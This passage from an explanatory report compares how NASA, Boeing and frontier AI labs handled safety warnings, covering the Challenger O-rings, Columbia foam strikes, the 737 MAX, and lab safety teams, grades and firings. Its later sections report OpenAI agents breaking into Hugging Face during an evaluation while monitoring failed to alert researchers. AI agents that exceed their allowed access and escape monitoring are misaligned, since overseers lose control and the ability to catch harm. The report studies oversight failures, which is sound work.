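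In the five-team example, an evaluator would ask the data team whether descriptions of the tests had got into the training text. The release team would ask the evaluators which problems a model could still have after passing. Asking these questions wouldn't require a theory of superintelligence, and either one might uncover the flaw.

Some of Widder and Nafus's participants already worked like this. One said his team had removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn a face detection program into one for identifying people. Anyone determined could still build the missing parts, but it would take more work. Another participant looked through a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realized that the system would report people for taking a break. She may have been the only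 one who had looked at the data. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to encourage this. Companies could keep the modules as they are and say more clearly who has to answer which ethical questions. They could strengthen the links between modules, for example by having customers routinely ask suppliers where their data came from. Or they could give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. One team that did this met weekly with community health workers for 19 months to produce a patient intake form. No lab in a race would accept that pace, and a general-purpose model has no single community to meet with. Stronger links between teams seem the most realistic option for a frontier lab, since the teams already work for the same company.

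Located accountability covers catastrophic risk poorly, because most of the people who would suffer have no working relation with anyone at the lab. It also depends on how the organization responds when someone speaks up. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She learned that a client asking for help was involved in harming migrant families, and she and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Her manager was supportive, but a senior executive replied, in effect, "do your job", and warned that otherwise anyone might refuse work over personal values. The company then hired a contractor to help the client. Francine had noticed the harm and told the right people, but she had no authority to stop the work.

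## How have engineering organizations come to accept warning signs?

Francine's managers understood her objection and overruled it. Organizations can also continue dangerous work because the people in charge no longer see warning signs as evidence of danger. The best-documented example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven.

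The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss of the shuttle to a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for more than four years that flights were damaging these rings.

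### How the limit moved

Each booster was a stack of steel segments connected at "field joints", and a further joint attached the nozzle. Each joint had two O-rings, so that the secondary ring could seal the joint if the primary one failed. The designers didn't expect hot gas to touch either ring, because a layer of putty was supposed to keep it away. NASA's rules required such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still get home if a part failed.

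The first warning came in 1977, when Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at high pressure. The engineers expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, enough that the secondary O-ring might not seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign. In January 1979 he drafted a memo calling Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but the Rogers Commission found no reply to it. Shuttle flights began in 1981.

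| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Kept flying, and did not report the damage at the top-level review for the next launch |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests had confirmed that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened | Stopped classifying the joint as having a backup, then waived the fail-safe rule |
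| February to March 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January to February 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot had passed primary rings and heat had reached a secondary ring | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |
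| December 1985 to January 1986 | Damage continued and no fix was ready | Thiokol asked to close the problem, and NASA's tracking system listed it as closed five days before *Challenger* flew |

In 1984 NASA in effect stopped requiring that the booster rings show no damage and began accepting up to 0.090 inches of erosion, which left a margin of about 5%. A year later, one ring lost almost twice the limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed the primary ring would seal. NASA decided that the leak test on that joint had used too little pressure to reveal a bad seal, and raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed seal should have cast doubt on the same calculation for the field joints.

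The stronger leak test also made damage more common, because it blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Mulloy and a Thiokol manager told the Commission they had known about this effect. They accepted more erosion to be more certain that the primary ring was in position, which made sense only if the erosion was harmless.

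Some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed by then. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members began a progress report with the word "HELP!" because other departments kept delaying the work. Brian Russell told the Commission that he wrote the internal letter asking to close the problem "Because I was asked to do it."

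### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. No shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F. In flight, the O-rings had well under a second to seal a joint. Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

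That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the launch by telephone. Lund recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

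Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. When NASA asked everyone on the line whether they had anything to add, nobody spoke.

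Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realized only days later that the roles had switched. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, because a lack of data stops a launch if engineers must show that it is safe, but lets it go ahead if they must show that it is dangerous.

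They did have better evidence than they used. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

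7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 = 0.003

That is about 1 in 300, but these counts cover only the field joints. With the nozzle joints included, the Commission's data show damage or heating on half of the warmer flights, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11. The engineers could have made a strong case that cold was dangerous, but they couldn't have proved it. They had no flights near the forecast temperature, which was arguably a better reason to wait than anything in the data. The air was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the Commission put the joint's temperature at 31°F.

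The two most senior managers responsible for the launch never heard about the argument, because Mulloy and his superior considered it a matter for their own level. A general on the Commission told Mulloy that if he himself had spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. The director of Marshall heard at about five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had settled it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were against launching.

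### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

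Engineers did not always agree with each other. Engineers at the manufacturer estimated the main engines' risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. But two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in its loss, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate for the whole shuttle than to management's.

The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* gave very little reason to prefer the managers' estimate of the risk to the engineers' higher one. If the true risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The damaged rings were more informative, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

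Feynman compared relying on earlier successes to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot. He also objected when officials said that the rings had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded them only a third of the way to failure. A bridge built to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

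### Did managers knowingly gamble?

According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people took this to mean that the managers had gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who described structural secrecy, expected to find much the same, but after reading the records in the National Archives, she decided that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, explains the disaster by three mechanisms.

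After the Moon landings, NASA could no longer count on generous budgets, so it won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that the vehicle would largely pay for itself by flying often. That promise created production pressure. Vaughan explained in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that engineers knew the schedule was important without being told. As long as they had figures showing that the boosters were safe to fly, they could not interrupt flights to find out why the rings were behaving unexpectedly.

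Vaughan uses "the normalization of deviance" to describe how the engineers and managers took evidence that the design wasn't working as predicted, analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable. The first decision mattered most, because it could serve as a precedent for every later one. Reclassifying the evidence was easier because several undamaged flights often followed a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked. The engineers thought the cold before the January 1985 launch was a freak event, so they didn't hurry to collect data on temperature. By mid-1985, erosion was so frequent that they took it as confirmation that they understood the joint.

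Most of the harm from structural secrecy came on the night before the launch, when the people at the three sites couldn't see each other. While Thiokol's engineers were in their private discussion, the senior decision-maker at Marshall was listing people to call to stop the launch, but the engineers didn't know this. Nor did people at the other sites know that the engineers still objected.

The engineers who protested that night had themselves recommended earlier launches with the same flaw, which is Vaughan's best evidence that the managers did not knowingly gamble. The managers could also have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still colder than Thiokol's limit, but people who believed the cold might kill the crew would probably have taken such an easy precaution. Vaughan reports that all but two of the engineers thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed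 and unlikely to persuade managers.

She goes too far in claiming that NASA's managers followed every rule for launch decisions. The Commission found that they should have reported the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management and did not. An honest mistake can also still involve neglect. Lund had written in August 1985 that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic. People who believed that had good reason to find out quickly how cold affected the rings, yet Boisjoly recalled "no scramble to get temperature data".

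### *Columbia*

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry.

The history of the foam resembles that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but they had happened on many flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat them as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged a booster. Managers gave the problem a lower status than similar earlier events and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after *Columbia*'s flight.

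Information also failed to move upward. Vaughan (2006) reports in *NASA Revisited* that worried engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but managers refused because they had already decided, without adequate data, that the damage could wait until after landing. The board criticized NASA's safety staff for staying silent about the long history of foam strikes.

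The case differs from *Challenger* in two ways. NASA had classed damage to the heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter before the first shuttle flew, so its standards had less room to drift. The board also found no series of memos showing engineers' growing worry, like the one written at Thiokol.

The effect of production pressure is less certain. When Vaughan testified in April 2003, she had seen no evidence that such pressure directly affected decisions about *Columbia*. The board's final report put more weight on it, describing a tight schedule tied to the construction of the International Space Station. NASA kept flying while the engineering work on the foam was incomplete.

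*Columbia* is also a weaker test of Vaughan's theory than it appears. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter in which the board compared the two accidents. The board's chairman read her book two weeks after the disaster and recommended it to his colleagues. The postponed deadline and the refused request for pictures are facts, but investigators who had not read Vaughan might have organized them differently.

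### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had let the software act on a single sensor.

Production pressure fits the case of the Boeing 737 MAX well. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had hurried to compete with a new Airbus model and was determined to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds to a fault in MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

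Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" only partly fits the 737 MAX case, because it doesn't cover deliberate deception. Indonesian investigators found that a crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the first crash and had landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew's report left out important details, and the plane flew again the next morning. That warning could have been lost without anyone intending harm. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

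The normalization of deviance fits the Boeing 737 MAX worst. The plane had been in service for only about 17 months before the first crash, which left little time for anyone to get used to a series of worsening faults. The mistakes were mostly in the original design and its approval. After the crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots what to do and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Officials presumably thought the reminder would control the risk until then, but they had an explicit estimate that the risk was large, and NASA's managers in 1986 did not think they had one.

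### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually produce disasters however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help much, because every device makes the system more complex. Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. Operators need freedom to deal with the surprises of a complex system, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so requires strict central control.

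Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which had far fewer serious accidents than his theory seemed to imply. In these "high-reliability organizations", people reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment and treated small faults as possible signs of large ones. Whoever knew most about a problem had authority over it, so on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

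The two views are partly compatible, since Perrow can accept that good management makes accidents rarer and his opponents can accept that it never rules them out. They disagree about how far an organization can learn to manage a dangerous technology. Aircraft carrier crews launch and land planes thousands of times, which gives them practice and many small errors to learn from, whereas NASA had flown the shuttle only 24 times before the Challenger accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. He found more close calls than its safety record suggested, and officials who had reasons to hide them. He thought this supported Perrow's theory, although the arsenal has still never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

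*Challenger* doesn't fit Perrow's theory very well, because engineers had identified the part that failed and explained how it might fail. Perrow agreed that the accident was not a normal accident in his sense. He thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers had overruled engineers who were right. Vaughan's view that such a mistake could happen in any organization, even under the best conditions, is in some ways more pessimistic than Perrow's. The *Columbia* board drew on both theories but thought neither fitted *Columbia* entirely.

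### Organizations that had no accident

Most of this research starts with a disaster and looks backward. That makes it easy to find warnings that people ignored, but it doesn't show how often organizations ignore similar warnings and come to no harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 organizations brush aside warnings and 10% of them have a disaster, while the other 40 are careful and 5% of them have one. There will be 8 disasters, and a researcher who studies them will find ignored warnings in 6. Those warnings might then look like a reliable sign of approaching disaster, although 54 of the 60 careless organizations never had one. (These numbers are invented.)

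Feynman found a real case of this kind in the shuttle's main engines, which he examined to see if the boosters were unusual. Cracks had appeared in turbine blades after as little as 1,375 seconds of running, adjusted for power. NASA's original rule would have limited blades to about half the time that test samples had survived. Instead, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that point. Officials also argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman saw the same gradual loosening of standards as in the boosters, yet all three engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight.

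The example supports the objection, since NASA loosened its standards for the engines without causing a disaster, but it doesn't show that loosening them was safe. An organization can raise its risk of disaster from 1 in 1,000 flights to 1 in 50 and still probably get through its next 20 flights without one. Studying accidents can reveal how a warning came to be ignored, but measuring how much ignoring it raised the risk requires comparisons.

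For comparison, the Columbia board looked at other faults that NASA had found during the same period and under the same pressures, such as damaged wiring and cracked metal balls in a support strut. NASA still stopped launches for these, sometimes for months, because engineers could see how they might destroy a shuttle. Production pressure seems to have done the most harm where the danger was ambiguous enough for people to honestly disagree about it.

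### Five signs to look for

The three accidents suggest five signs that an organization is getting used to danger. None proves that an accident is coming, and each resembles something good engineers do every day.

| Sign | How it differs from ordinary engineering |
|---|---|
| People redraw a limit after breaching it | Engineers revise limits when they learn something new, but the new evidence should justify the change even if nobody had breached the old limit |
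| Objectors have to prove danger | Reviewers should challenge every analysis, but missing data should not count in favor of going ahead |
| Warnings don't reach the people who decide | Senior managers can't hear about every fault, but they should hear about any that would change their decision |
| The schedule overrides tests | All testing has to end at some point, but a launch date should not stay fixed while the date for finishing a test keeps slipping |
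| People treat past luck as proof of safety | A good record is evidence if there have been enough trials to reveal the risk, and 24 flights can't rule out a risk of 1 in 100 |

Some of these signs are harder to recognize at AI developers than at NASA or Boeing. Engineers could tell that the O-rings were departing from their design because the design didn't allow gas to touch them. The AI industry has no agreed standard for how a safe model must behave. Frontier labs write their own limits, so a lab can avoid breaching one by wording it loosely, and an outsider may have no fixed standard to measure any drift against.

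AI developers also have few comparable accidents to learn from. Feynman could check NASA's estimates against nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Nobody has a similar record for AI systems that might escape human control, so a lab's managers and engineers could disagree about the risk as widely as NASA's did, and nobody could tell whose estimate was closer.

Finally, AI systems change much faster than shuttles did. NASA flew broadly the same boosters for almost five years, so damage on one flight was a warning about the next. A lab may replace a model within months with one that has different abilities and faults. This makes a good record even weaker evidence of safety, but it also gives labs more legitimate reasons to rewrite their limits, because a test designed for one model may be of little use for its successor.

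## How much time, staff and authority does safety get in today's labs?

The Rogers Commission could read NASA's memos and question its managers under oath, but no outsider has had such broad access to a frontier lab. Public knowledge of safety work inside these companies comes from policies they publish, surveys they choose to answer, anonymous sources, and former employees, who often left unhappily. These sources are enough to look for three of the signs that preceded earlier accidents: tests overridden to meet schedules, warnings that don't reach decision-makers, and objectors who have to prove that something is dangerous.

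### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. The company admitted that it had no solution. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

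Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It got much less from the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips between budgets. Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

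Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The sources disagreed about the cause. Most said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. One said the team had been short of it from the start.

The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI may not technically have broken it. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team that received 1% to 2% in its first year would have been on schedule, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

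The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that the company's total tripled every year (an invented rate). Even if the team had received the equivalent of 20% of the 2023 amount every year, its share of the total after three years would have been:

20% ÷ 3³ = 0.7%

When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that safety work had to match the stakes. They said the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing over theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI had created Superalignment to prepare for models that did not exist yet, though focusing on current models is a defensible way to do research.

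OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since. Its AGI Readiness team broke up in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also split up Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that the *Financial Times* had described roughly the same arrangement.

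A lab can reorganize a safety team without neglecting safety. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner and have more say in the launch than a separate team would. But a long-term problem needs someone to keep working on it, and none of the teams OpenAI set up for superhuman AI has lasted a year and a half.

### Time, staff and computing power today

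No frontier lab appears to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety. The figures for OpenAI come from former staff and journalists and describe a team that no longer exists. Staffing figures are also old. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but reorganizations have changed which jobs count as safety work, so it is hard to say how many people do comparable work there now.

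The time that testers get with a model matters because some failures are rare. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and that testers can run and check 2,000 tasks a day. Their chance of seeing the behavior at least once in two days is:

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 0.33

With two weeks, the chance rises to 94%. Customers who ran a million tasks a day would meet the same failure about a hundred times on the first day. These figures are invented and assume that testers recognize the failure when they see it. Labs don't routinely say how many days their testers had, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real launch.

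The best recent evidence about schedules comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. Few people were better placed to see whether testing had to fit the launch date. But this is a general complaint about pace, and it doesn't point to a particular test that OpenAI cut short.

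Testing before a launch can also be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A lab therefore needs to assess a model before its own staff use it widely. Outside reviewers had already recommended that OpenAI do this.

### How the labs compare

That recommendation appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most detailed public comparison of the labs. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test models before release and how a company protects whistleblowers. Seven reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, with each reviewer covering the areas they knew best. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale from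 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
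| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's summary table, no company got better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. (The summary's text gives the highest grade as C-, which contradicts the table.) The three companies that say the most about building such AI got the best grades for preparing for it, but the reviewers still called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

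The letter grades overstate or understate some differences between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C, though OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. More importantly, the grades rest mostly on what companies disclose. The institute concedes that it can't verify their claims or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer its survey, so some of their failing grades may reflect missing information.

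The reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have warned about the danger for years, so the panel wasn't a cross-section of AI researchers either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share such concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to modify, since the customer then decides on the safeguards. Reviewers skeptical of the danger might have given higher grades for existential safety, but they would almost certainly still have noticed when a company had published no safety framework.

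The evidence also stops a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment takes no account of it.

### Who can stop a release?

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers asked OpenAI to remove this power. If the person hearing an objection also wants to launch, the objector will probably have to prove that the model is dangerous, just as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe to launch. Still, somebody has to make the final decision, and a chief executive is at least easy to identify afterward.

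OpenAI's leaders may have bypassed a similar body before. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article reports that before OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the board had found that he "had not been forthcoming" about a range of issues, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. The article doesn't show that Altman ordered the breach. He soon returned, and according to Tech Brew, his allies now fill the board that can fire him.

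Anthropic received the highest grade for governance, and the reviewers praised its commitment to third-party audits. They also asked it to replace its qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. A vague threshold, much like an override, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a release, because they must first persuade others that the model has crossed it.

There is better evidence that Anthropic sometimes holds back models or pauses training. It judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. It paused some training after the summer's break-ins, and in November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. These decisions presumably hurt its business. But Anthropic's leaders made them, so the decisions don't show whether its safety staff could stop a release that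 Amodei wanted.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. The order shows only that the government and Anthropic disagreed about the risk, and the government may have been wrong.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell which body inside the company, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement. They recommended appointing an executive risk officer and clarifying who decides. The company has made progress by widening its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and its own staff's use of models, but this doesn't settle who can act on the dangers the framework lists.

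At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking release decisions to whether a model had crossed the company's own thresholds. xAI may have unpublished procedures, but it ignored the survey, where it could have described them.

Meta has published a safety framework and pays people who find certain catastrophic flaws. According to Fortune, Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe. Anyone who believes this has less reason to give a safety team a veto, so Meta's approach may reflect disagreement more than neglect.

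None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. Alibaba Cloud has safety staff working on its Qwen models and a separate security team, and Z.ai has some protections for models used inside the company. The reviewers thought the grades of all three mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". Relying on regulators could work if they were looking for the same dangers, but the companies' documents don't show whether they are. The Index leaves out Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

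### Warnings that nobody received

Before the *Challenger* disaster, a warning was raised but stopped one level below the people who needed it. By contrast, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring software failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, although the activity leading up to the break-in had begun in May. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and now checks much more of the agents' written reasoning.

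The failure matters for authority as well as for technology, because even with an absolute veto, OpenAI's safety staff couldn't have blocked behavior they didn't know about.

Anthropic's monitors flag far more transcripts than its staff can read, and the company can't see everything its customers do. When interviewers asked Amodei what part Anthropic's model might have played in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran, he said he didn't know how the military had used the model. Military secrecy is probably much of the reason, but a company can't learn from a harm without finding out whether it contributed.

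Warnings can also come from outside evaluators. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two safety research groups, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. Their report described the scale of the attack in detail, but they called their investigation brief. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would also expand access. Evaluators still can't stop a release, but they can make it much harder for a company to claim it didn't know about the risks.

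### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to that month's newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, even though the agents involved belonged to a rival company.

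Evan Hubinger, who also takes the risk of extinction seriously, has stayed at Anthropic to lead its alignment work. So the two men disagreed less about the danger than about whether to leave. Amodei called for the industry to slow down within days of Coxon's warnings, though the summer's break-ins had also given him reasons to do so.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Aircraft carrier crews also learn from repeated errors, but their errors stay small, while OpenAI's are getting larger if Robinson is right. The company replied that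 it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

He also said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Rapid hiring would explain most of that, but it also means few people there can remember why the company set its older limits where it did.

The dispute over the three people OpenAI dismissed around the start of October is harder to judge. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

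According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email, using access that OpenAI had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked.

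OpenAI disputes their accounts. It said in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and does "not terminate employees for raising concerns".

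Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can raise a real concern and also break a rule about documents. OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly what the three did, so outsiders can't check. The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. If people on the safety teams believe Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will be more careful about what they tell METR. The three, who have a stake in the dispute, say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

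Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models in place until independent oversight exists.

### What departures can show

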